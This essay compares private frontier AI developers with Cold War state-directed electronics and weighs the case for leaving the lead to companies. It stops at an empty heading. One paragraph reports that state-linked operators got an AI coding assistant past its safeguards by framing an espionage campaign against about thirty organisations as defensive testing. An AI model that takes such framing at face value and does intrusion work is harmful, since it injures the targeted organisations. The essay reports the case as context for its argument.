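# Private technology companies in great-power competition when the state does not direct them

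## Why companies rather than governments build frontier AI

Private companies design, finance and own the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the United States. The federal government buys from these companies and regulates them, but it does not tell them what to build or when to stop. In contrast, it funded and set the goals for most earlier technologies of similar military importance, including the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the early internet. The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as part of their great-power competition, so the American government depends on firms with their own owners, customers and opinions for something it regards as vital.

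### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of tasks, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays or routing parcels. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples, and observes that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the leading systems. A company that trains frontier AI is a frontier developer.

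During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers until the network predicts that material well. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run the model, so controlling a frontier system in practice means controlling a very large file and the machines needed to use it. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on servers they own or rent and sell access over the internet, so they can set conditions of use and cut off customers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced one called Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Once people have downloaded such a model, neither the company nor any government can recall it.

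Frontier AI is also a dual-use technology, and its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding assistant to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report the company's estimate that the assistant did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had got past its safeguards by presenting the job as defensive testing. They mostly needed programming skill, which software firms also pay for. Defenders can use the same skill to find vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers do.

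### Compute, talent, data and capital

The largest cost is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 at about $16 billion and Anthropic's at about $7 billion, most of it for rented capacity. OpenAI has also signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle that begins in 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of building a system that matches the best multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At those rates, a training effort that costs $100 million today would cost between $800 million and $4.3 billion in three years.

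Talent is also scarce, because much of the knowledge about how to train these systems is not in textbooks. Adam Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that companies hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their weaknesses. The amounts paid for this talent support his argument. In 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a small company that makes coding software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees as part of the deal. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first funding round.

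Developers can collect much of their data from the public internet, but they now also pay for material that does not exist there. Mercor, which connects AI developers with doctors, lawyers and other specialists who help train models, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025.

Together, these costs explain why universities, which did much of the early research in the field, no longer build the leading systems. The median federal AI grant between 2013 and 2024 was $304,000. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 such grants, worth $15.9 billion in total, roughly what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 alone. Academics still publish and train the people the companies hire, but they cannot pay for the computing hardware that leading systems need.

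Companies build frontier AI partly because general-purpose systems have civilian buyers. According to Stanford HAI, which describes its figures as directional rather than precise, OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026 was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion. Federal AI contracts totaled $810 million in 2024. A developer that can sell to everybody has little need for a government sponsor, and established technology firms could also draw on profits from older businesses such as search and advertising. Cost does not explain why the government stayed out, since governments have paid for very large projects before.

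The other part of the explanation is policy. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the yearly account from the programme that coordinates federal computing research, describes government AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". A different government could choose differently, and there are signs of interest in doing so. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to lead the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI that has been compared to the Manhattan Project. The department's AI research budget for fiscal 2025, excluding its nuclear weapons agency, was about $560 million. It requested less for the following year, but it made that request before the order.

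### Who spends what

Public and private figures on this subject measure different things, so the table below lists them separately. Writers often draw conclusions from comparing just one of each. The last row draws on Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tallies the spending plans that the large technology companies announce each quarter.

| Measure | Amount | What it includes | What it leaves out | Source |
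|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research outside the Pentagon | About $3.3 billion, fiscal 2025 | Research on AI itself, plus the AI share of other computing research | Classified programmes | NITRD |
| Pentagon AI research | About $0.85 billion, fiscal 2025 | The same kinds of work at the military research agency DARPA and other Pentagon offices | Classified programmes | NITRD |
| Pentagon AI contracts | About $0.6 billion, 2024 | Contracts and similar agreements with an identifiable AI component | Grants | Stanford HAI |
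| US private AI investment | $285.9 billion, 2025 | Venture capital and private equity put into AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million | Large firms' spending on their own data centres | Stanford HAI |
| Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion, planned for 2026 | Chips, buildings, power, cooling and other fixed assets, at home and abroad | Salaries and other running costs | Fitzgerald |

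Segal gives $3.3 billion as Washington's spending on non-defence AI research for fiscal 2025. That matches the president's request for the year, $3,316.1 million, in a series that NITRD labels "nondefense". But NITRD's breakdown by agency shows that the request included some $676 million for DARPA and other Pentagon offices, so the civilian part was nearer $2.6 billion. The $3.3 billion in the table comes from the later estimate, which is based on the money Congress appropriated. That was about $4.2 billion in total, and subtracting the Pentagon's $0.85 billion leaves about $3.3 billion, which matches the request only by coincidence.

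Very little of that money goes to anything like a frontier model. Nearly two thirds of the non-Pentagon total goes through the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, much of it for medical data and basic science. The request for fiscal 2026, Pentagon included, fell to just over $2.8 billion, though NITRD cautions that actual spending tends to exceed requests. Stanford HAI, which adds up awards rather than budgets, counts about $5.9 billion in AI grants and contracts for 2024, about 50% more than NITRD reports for that fiscal year.

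Only partial counts of the Pentagon's AI spending are available. Its research budget and its AI contracts may overlap, and Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that the research reports exclude classified programmes. Neither count is likely to include all the AI bought as part of larger weapons or software purchases. The true total is almost certainly higher than the table shows, but these sources do not establish by how much.

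Private investment is large and unevenly spread across deals. Segal compared his $3.3 billion figure with $109 billion of American private investment in 2024; a year later, the private figure had more than doubled. Worldwide, 28 of some 5,500 deals exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round. Quartz notes that Google and OpenAI help support Stanford's index and that people at AI companies wrote part of it, which is a reason for some care with the index's commentary, though the investment totals come from Quid, a commercial database.

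The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 capital spending rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion at the end of October, when Microsoft trimmed its plan because of late deliveries. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Meta's data centres also run its social networks and Amazon's cloud also serves customers who don't use AI. Most of the money goes on chips and server sites, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

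It is unclear how long the companies can sustain this spending. A Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, calculates that in the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations. A year earlier, their operating cash had exceeded this spending by $144 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in, and Alphabet and Meta have turned to selling securities to cover the shortfall. Investors reacted to the quarterly results by cutting nearly $900 billion from the market value of the large technology companies. America's lead in frontier AI therefore depends partly on shareholders continuing to tolerate this spending, and they could stop for reasons unrelated to China.

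Adding the private rows together can count the same dollar twice. For example, an investor puts money into OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company for capacity, and the cloud company buys chips. Spending on research grants also buys different things from spending on data centres. It is fairer to compare one developer's compute spending with all federal research spending. OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on compute in 2025 as all federal agencies together spent on unclassified AI research.

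### How closely a company is tied to the state

Four questions describe how a government is tied to the makers of a technology: who pays for the development, who sets its goals, who owns the result, and who decides how it is used. Government and makers are closely coupled when the state pays, sets the goals and controls who may use the technology. The table applies these questions to five arrangements, from the closest to the loosest.

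| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who sets the goals? | Who owns the result? | Who decides its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | The state | The state | The state |
| Defence contractor | The state, by contract | The state, in its specifications | The state owns the product; the firm often keeps designs and know-how | The state |
| Company that sells to the state among others | Investors and all customers | The company | The company | Both, through contract terms |
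| Company under regulation only | Investors and private customers | The company | The company | The company, within the law |
| Company that refuses a government customer | Investors and other customers | The company | The company | The company, which shuts the state out |

American frontier developers that take government work belong in the middle row. Procurement, the government's purchase of goods and services, gives officials influence through the terms of each contract, but not over what the company trains next. Contract money also did not go mainly to frontier developers. The largest recipient of federal AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 was ECS, an information technology contractor in Virginia.

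In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode as a warning to allied countries, whose businesses and officials lost access without notice. The government had not paid for the models, set their goals or owned them, but for a time it determined who could use them. Regulation alone can give a state as much control over a model's use as ownership does, at least when the state wants to stop a use, though compelling one is harder.

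Refusal is seldom total. A company may sell to the armed forces and still forbid certain uses, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. That case falls between the middle and bottom rows.

Writers disagree sharply about what to do when the state decides so little about frontier AI. Some would leave companies in charge, arguing that commercial competition created the country's lead and that heavy-handed or politicised intervention could lose it. Others favour state direction because they believe a technology with such consequences for national security belongs under a government that can decide when its development starts and stops. A more sceptical group regards the largest companies as powers in their own right, which public authority must constrain whether or not they help to beat a rival country. Others argue that a company should be able to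 refuse uses it objects to, even by its own country's military.

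## How the United States tied industry to the state in the Cold War, and what has changed

From the late 1940s to the 1960s, the US government paid for most of the country's research and was often the first customer for new technology. The companies that did the work were mostly private, and officials tied them to national goals through research contracts, government laboratories run by companies, early purchases, secrecy rules, and limits on patents and foreign sales. A large electronics firm might deal with several of these at once and could still refuse some.

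### How the ties worked

Much Cold War research ran on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government paid a company's approved expenses, usually with a fee on top. These suited work that nobody could price in advance, but they gave companies less reason to economise than a fixed price, under which the seller loses money if the work costs more. In 1956, for example, the Army Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving the production of transistors, the small electronic switches that were replacing vacuum tubes. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that the Army paid for all the engineering design and development at twelve firms, while the firms paid for their own equipment and plant space. The firms therefore risked some of their own money and owned the factories afterwards.

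The government worked more closely with industry on nuclear weapons. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to manage Sandia, the government laboratory in New Mexico that engineered the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, took over that November and charged no profit or fee. The government owned the site and the weapons and decided what the laboratory should work on, while AT&T supplied managers and industrial methods until 1993.

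The armed forces also bought new semiconductor devices early. They had good reason to, since a 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems had left 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment working unsatisfactorily. In the middle and late 1950s the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers, according to figures that Slomovic cites, and it demanded devices that could survive heat and radiation. Federal agencies bought 38% of all American semiconductors in 1955 and 48% in 1960.

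Secrecy rules gave officials a say over whom a company could employ. To do classified work, a firm needed government clearance for its premises and for the staff involved. In 1953 the Navy withdrew William Greene's clearance because of alleged Communist associations. Greene was the general manager of Engineering and Research Corporation, which made equipment for the armed services, and the company dismissed him because he could no longer do his job. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither Congress nor the president had authorised a process that denied him the chance to confront his accusers. President Eisenhower issued new rules the next year, and the clearance system continued.

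Companies knew that secrecy could deprive them of a market. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, worried that the military would classify the transistor and restrict it to military uses, so it told the armed forces about it only a week before announcing it publicly in 1948. Slomovic notes that Bell could do this only because the government had not funded the research. Once officials knew, they moved quickly to give Bell a development contract.

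The Pentagon generally let contractors keep the patents on their inventions and took a free licence for government use, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited private patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. The military also wanted more than one supplier for important parts, so firms often had to share designs and know-how with a competitor. AT&T gave up much more to settle an antitrust case. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, but the Defense Department opposed a break-up because it valued Western Electric's military work. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents without royalties to almost any applicant and stay out of most businesses other than telephones and government work. Other companies could then build on its inventions in markets that AT&T could not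 enter.

Companies also needed the government's permission to sell abroad. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to coordinate limits on their sales to communist countries. The US government sometimes blocked sales to allies as well. In the mid-1960s it would not let the American company Control Data sell its 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, to France's atomic energy commission, which was working on a hydrogen bomb. Partly in response, the French government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build a national computer industry.

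### The integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components and their connections in one piece of semiconductor. Before chips, manufacturers wired separate components together, and each connection could fail, which became a serious problem as military equipment grew more complicated. The B-58 bomber of the late 1950s carried about twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War.

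Credit for the integrated circuit, or chip, is disputed. In the 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different way of shrinking electronics, but the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working version in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young California company, worked out in 1959 how to make chips in quantity. A 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Slomovic quotes, concluded that defence-sponsored projects had directly produced almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s booklet in which Air Force Systems Command describes the Air Force's own programme, instead attributes the birth and rapid growth of chips to wise Pentagon policy, Air Force management and a "spirited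 response by industry", in that order.

But the inventors knew what the military wanted. Kilby's company apparently had only military buyers in mind, and the Air Force soon gave it $1.15 million to design and make circuits for specific functions. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided not to use chips in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for the Apollo Moon programme would use chips, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production.

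| Year | Government share of US chip shipments | Sold to the federal government ($ million) | Sold to everybody else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The table draws on Slomovic's figures, and the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. They include orders from the military, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the aviation regulator. The government's share of sales fell every year even though its purchases kept growing. Between 1965 and 1968, government purchases doubled, while sales to all other buyers rose about ninefold, from $22 million to $197 million.

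Early orders mattered because chips were very hard to make. Manufacturers produce many identical circuits on a thin slice of silicon, and a circuit works only if all its components do. If half the transistors on a slice are good, a circuit that needs four of them will work only one time in sixteen. Even when 90% are good, a circuit that needs twenty will work about 12% of the time. The buyer of the working chips has to cover the cost of the failed ones, so raising the yield, or the proportion that work, lowers the price. Manufacturers learn what causes the faults by making a great many chips, so they need customers who will buy them while they are still expensive.

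Purchases for Apollo show how fast chip prices fell. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes how the Navy first paid $1,000 each for 64 of Kilby's circuits, which Texas Instruments made by hand and delivered too late for the missile project that wanted them. In early 1962 the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo computer bought 100 chips from Fairchild at $43.50 each. It then bought nearly 200,000, mostly from Fairchild, at an average of $20 to $30. By late 1964 manufacturers were quoting commercial buyers about $3 for a similar simple circuit in orders approaching 100,000. The Apollo chips had to pass much stricter tests, so their prices are not fully comparable with the commercial ones.

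It is harder to say how much of the fall the orders caused. When Fairchild struggled to meet Apollo's demand in 1963, a technician there suggested a way of growing silicon layers that other engineers had recently developed for transistors, and yields rose more than 25-fold. The technique did not come from the Apollo contract, but the size of the order made the problem urgent and the solution worth the effort. According to Slomovic, government buying also helped because progress payments gave companies cash before they delivered, and military engineers told them in detail what had gone wrong.

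Laws also writes that Apollo consumed 60% of American chip production in 1963. At $20 to $30 each, 200,000 chips would have cost $4 million to $6 million, well short of 60% of that year's $16 million in shipments. Either the 60% is a share of the number of chips rather than their dollar value, or it is too high. The Computer History Museum says only that the Apollo computer was the largest user of chips through 1965.

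Noyce gave his account in 1964, when he was running Fairchild's semiconductor business. He estimated that an initial government outlay of $2 million had grown into about $100 million of spending on research and development. He wrote that some of the new technology came directly from military subsidies, and much more from research that the subsidies had encouraged companies to pay for themselves. He thought the military also helped by providing a market, which gave suppliers a reason to finish the work and build factories. His $100 million is a round number from an interested party, and he did not show how he had reached it. He also expected military and space uses to take as much as 55% of chips in 1970, but the government's share had already dropped well below that by 1968. Still, his description of the military's role fits the other evidence better than the Air Force's does.

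### How the ties loosened

Civilian customers arrived quickly once chips were cheap and had proved reliable. Scientific Data Systems, a new company, shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The computer maker Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million chips of a new type from Fairchild. The main chipmakers then became less interested in Apollo's exacting requirements, even before the first Moon landing and although the government had helped start their industry. Philco-Ford, which was trying to get back into semiconductors, made most of the 800,000 chips for the version of the Apollo computer that went to the Moon.

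The same thing happened more slowly across American research. In 1964 the federal government paid for about two-thirds of all research and development in the United States, the highest share on record. In 2024 it paid for about 19%, an estimated $148 billion of $792 billion in 2017 dollars, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* from NCSES, the federal agency that collects these statistics. Federal spending nearly doubled after inflation over those sixty years, from $78 billion, but business spending grew much faster.

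The money that federal agencies pay companies to do research fell from about $45 billion in 1964, or 57% of all federal research funding, to about $28 billion in 2024. Most federal research money now goes to universities and government laboratories. The fall in the federal share therefore understates how much research contracts have declined as a tie between the government and companies.

The government's share of the whole semiconductor market had fallen to 6% by 1973, and military orders had become a nuisance to suppliers. Slomovic explains that the Pentagon wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, required a special reliability programme, and expected suppliers to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. The size of its orders was also hard to predict. Commercial customers bought more chips and had less demanding requirements.

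The Pentagon responded in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which paid companies to develop advanced chips for weapons. Its budget started at about $200 million and approached $1 billion. The programme resembled the old research contracts in some ways, but companies now had more to lose by accepting. The Pentagon restricted civilian use of the technology so that the Soviet Union could not copy it, and Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gave the likely security restrictions as a reason to stay out. The companies that joined put in about $300 million of their own and complained that they could not use the results freely. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips, because the managers of other weapons programmes, unlike their predecessors on Minuteman, didn't want to risk an untried technology.

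By the mid-1980s, Japanese chipmakers were taking market share from American ones, and the American industry, which had wanted no interference from Washington, asked for help. In 1986 it won an agreement with Japan to stop the sale of chips at unfairly low prices. Pentagon advisers worried that the armed forces would come to depend on foreign suppliers and recommended spending about $200 million a year on a joint manufacturing institute. In 1987 fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel and AT&T, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium based in Texas. Slomovic reports that the government contributed $100 million a year and the members $150 million.

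SEMATECH reversed the earlier relationship, in which the Pentagon bought chips for its own missiles and commercial industry benefited. The Pentagon now helped pay for better commercial manufacturing and hoped that the military would benefit. Observers in industry feared that officials would try to direct the research, and observers in government feared that the results would not meet military specifications. American chipmakers recovered in the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed, since Japan's economy weakened over the same years and American firms had moved into more profitable products. The consortium stopped taking federal money in 1996.

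In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to use commercial standards wherever possible instead of military specifications, the detailed rules for how suppliers must make a product. Congress passed a law that year to make it easier for agencies to buy commercial products. These changes saved money and gave the military access to technology it could no longer afford to develop alone. They also led officials to choose increasingly from what companies already sold.

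The government kept its power over exports, and in the 1990s it tried to use it to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign communications, and the police wanted to carry out wiretaps. The law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and officials generally allowed only keys of up to 40 bits in mass-market software. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore sold a 128-bit version of its web browser at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the weaker version in eight days by trying keys on spare computers.

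In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave copies of the keys with government agencies for investigators with legal authority. The administration planned to start the market by buying thousands of the devices itself, a method that had worked with Minuteman and Apollo, but few others wanted them. Businesses could not easily sell foreign customers a telephone whose keys the US government held, and civil liberties groups objected to the idea. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the key-holding feature while keeping the encryption.

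Officials offered looser encryption export rules to companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. Software companies replied that foreign competitors could write equally strong programs, and online shopping gave ordinary people a reason to want them. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength after a technical review. The companies largely won, though officials kept some controls, and a 1994 law still required telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. Private customers mattered more than in earlier disputes because the government was only a small part of the market.

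### Company independence and the Soviet comparison

Even in the Cold War, companies did not always do what the state wanted. Fairchild, which sold most of the first Apollo chips, largely avoided government research money. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Berlin, 2001) found that its managers disliked direct government contracts. Gordon Moore, then Fairchild's head of research, estimated in early 1963 that these contracts had taken up only about 5% of the laboratory's effort in the previous year, although he called the experience "invaluable". More than thirty years later, another Fairchild employee recalled that the company chose government projects that would also help its commercial products.

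Fairchild didn't rely on the government for funding and could decide what to research, but it did depend on the government as a buyer. A contract from Autonetics, which built Minuteman's guidance system, required Fairchild to document its manufacturing processes and set up special high-reliability production lines. In 1962 the government was buying essentially every chip that American companies sold. Noyce, who led Fairchild, later became the head of SEMATECH. Cold War executives could be as protective of their independence as today's are, but they had fewer customers outside the government.

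The Soviet Union tied its industry to the state much more tightly than the United States did. The state owned the factories, set their targets and decided who received the machines they made. Soviet engineers still built some of Europe's fastest early computers, and Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, from the late 1960s, was a respected design. But separate institutes and ministries produced machines that could not run one another's programs, and the country had too few computers and too little software for its economy.

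In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government and its allies decided to build their own compatible family, the Unified System, by copying IBM's design. The design worked, and copying it would give the whole bloc a common standard and a huge stock of existing programs. East German engineers had also already begun work on a compatible machine. Lebedev and other leading designers objected that a copy would always be behind the original, and some preferred to develop Soviet designs or cooperate with ICL, a British manufacturer.

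The critics were right about the timing, since IBM introduced the System/370 in 1970, before the first Unified System machines were in production. Soviet engineers then had to follow each new IBM product while their factories struggled to make enough reliable components. The Soviet Union was already behind in software and chip production when it decided to copy IBM, but copying made it harder to take a different path later.

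It is hard to judge how much of the Soviet failure was due to tight state control, because Western export limits kept out advanced equipment and the whole economy suffered from shortages and poor quality. The Soviet Union still succeeded under state control in rockets and nuclear weapons, where the government was the only customer and knew exactly what it wanted. Much of the improvement in computers, by contrast, came from many users wanting different things. Soviet factories answered mainly to production targets, and a dissatisfied customer usually had nowhere else to go. American chipmakers also started with one large buyer, but within a few years they had thousands of others.

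### Then and now

The table compares military electronics, where the government was the leading early customer, with frontier AI. Nuclear weapons work was more closely tied to the state than the middle column suggests, and some of it still is.

| | Cold War electronics, 1950s and 1960s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Companies used their own money, with help from research contracts and high-priced early orders | Investors, private customers and profits from older businesses pay for nearly all of it |
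| Goals | The military set demanding requirements; companies often chose how to meet them | Companies decide what to train; officials set terms for what they buy |
| Ownership | Companies owned their factories and usually their patents; the government often had a free licence | Companies own the models and control the weights, unless they publish them |
| Secrecy | Officials could classify research they paid for and decide who had access | Companies protect their own secrets; clearances cover classified government work |
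| Customers | The government bought all US chips in 1962 and 37% in 1968 | Businesses and consumers provide most of the revenue |
| Foreign sales | Washington licensed exports of advanced equipment and sometimes refused allies | Companies sell widely abroad, but Washington can intervene, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026 |

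## The case for leaving the technological lead to private companies

Supporters of the present arrangement want companies to keep the leading role they have taken over from the state. They argue that rival companies can raise more money than a ministry and build new systems faster. Companies also abandon a failed idea sooner, because a competitor will take their customers if they don't. The government can then buy whatever works, while investors bear the losses on the rest.

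The Cold War record gives some support to the case for leaving the technological lead to private companies. The Pentagon's programme to develop very fast chips was slow, and the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers. But the chip orders for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo programme show that officials could also move quickly when they knew exactly what they wanted.

Segal offers a moderate version of the view. He advises policymakers to build strong relations with AI companies and keep regulation friendly to innovation, and he expects the United States to keep its lead if they do. He warns that if they overstep or politicise the relationship, they could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American technology. He still wants some limits on companies, because he worries that they understand their systems better than regulators do. He wants a predictable balance between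 the companies and the state, and he thinks none exists now.

The Trump administration puts the case more strongly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet, says the president's 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership. In December 2025 Trump signed an order in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national AI framework. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that officials considered excessive, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order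 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The administration has followed only part of Segal's advice. It has left companies free to train what they like but bars federal agencies from using models it considers ideologically biased. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* points out that developers therefore have to adjust what they sell to the government. The Commerce Department's licence order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from some or all defence work. Segal reads this as an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate others. The policy gives companies few rules to follow, but they can't easily predict what officials will do.

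### Why spread may matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes an argument that helps this side, though it concerns nations more than companies. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* asks how new technology changes which countries are most powerful. Ding thinks the many scholars who focus on leading sectors are looking at the wrong stage of technological change. In their account, a country dominates an important new industry, earns near-monopoly profits for a while, and uses them to overtake its rivals.

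Ding starts with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and make other inventions more useful. They take decades to spread, so at first they do little for a country's productivity. Some countries spread them better than others, and Ding attributes much of the difference to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary workplaces. A country that spreads the technology well becomes more productive in many industries, while one that only dominates the new industry gains mostly there. After several decades, the first country has the stronger economy.

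Ding draws this conclusion from three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of four reviews with his reply, go through the cases:

- Britain pulled ahead in the first because machinery spread across many trades. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and businessmen.
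- Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and the use of interchangeable parts.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, helped by university degrees in computer science.

The Japanese case is the most useful test, because the leading-sector theory suggested that Japan would overtake the United States, but it didn't. Ding also statistically compares software engineering skills and computer use across a larger group of countries.

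He concludes that the United States is better placed than China in AI because it has a wider base of software skills and its businesses adopt new computing technology more readily. He criticises Washington for focusing on keeping inventions from leaking to China. He also thinks it would be self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to the supply of American AI engineers.

If Ding is right, a government gains less than it might expect from controlling the best model, and it could lose a lot by limiting who may use it. Companies that want millions of customers have a commercial reason to spread the technology. But his theory gives little support to those who want the state to do nothing. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, notes that governments in Ding's book design curricula, coordinate supply chains and reorganise institutions. Ding says that policies to spread a technology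 struggle to win political support because their benefits go to dispersed groups. AI developers gain from a better-trained workforce, but they are unlikely to pay for most of the training because everybody else gains too.

Wellisz (2024) states Ding's claim broadly in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, writing that wide adoption determines which nations rise to prominence. Several of the roundtable's reviewers think the evidence supports something narrower. Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, finds the history persuasive but doubts that policymakers can use it, because they can't be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose, and the long delay means that one country may have begun to overtake another decades before anyone notices. Ding replied that researchers can make reasonable estimates, for example by counting how many different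 kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He also thought it was the politicians' job to act on the answer, even an inconvenient one.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, see a risk of circular reasoning in Ding's argument. If the main evidence that a country had good training institutions is that technology spread there, the institutions can't explain the spread. Ding accepted that he had not specified which kinds of training work, because training had changed so much, from evening lectures to computer science degrees.

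David Kang, of the University of Southern California, questions the Japanese case. He thinks Japan was never likely to match the American economy because it had far fewer people. China has about four times as many people as the United States and could draw level with only a quarter of the American output per person. Ding answered that Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and that its total output reached 71%. But these two figures can't come from the same method. By Ding's account Japan had about half the American population, and half the people at 85% of the output per person would give an economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the exchange rate when the yen was very strong. On the lower figure Japan was a weaker challenger, so its failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence about diffusion.

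A more basic doubt is whether AI will behave like electricity. Segal describes a possible future in which AI systems help to build better ones so quickly that the countries behind never catch up. Being first would then matter enormously, and earlier industrial revolutions would be a poor guide. Some military uses also don't depend on wide adoption. A few skilled teams with a very capable model could attack another country's computer networks long before their own country's factories had adopted AI. Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, so it doesn't measure the military value of a six-month lead.

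### Rivalry among developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leading model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

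This is roughly what supporters of private competition would expect, since a developer that stops improving loses its place almost at once. It is weaker evidence that every new leader was an important advance. The count is of models, so it may include cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers' need for money pushes them to release many models that are only marginally better. Nobody can observe how fast a state-led project would have moved with the same engineers and budget.

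### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

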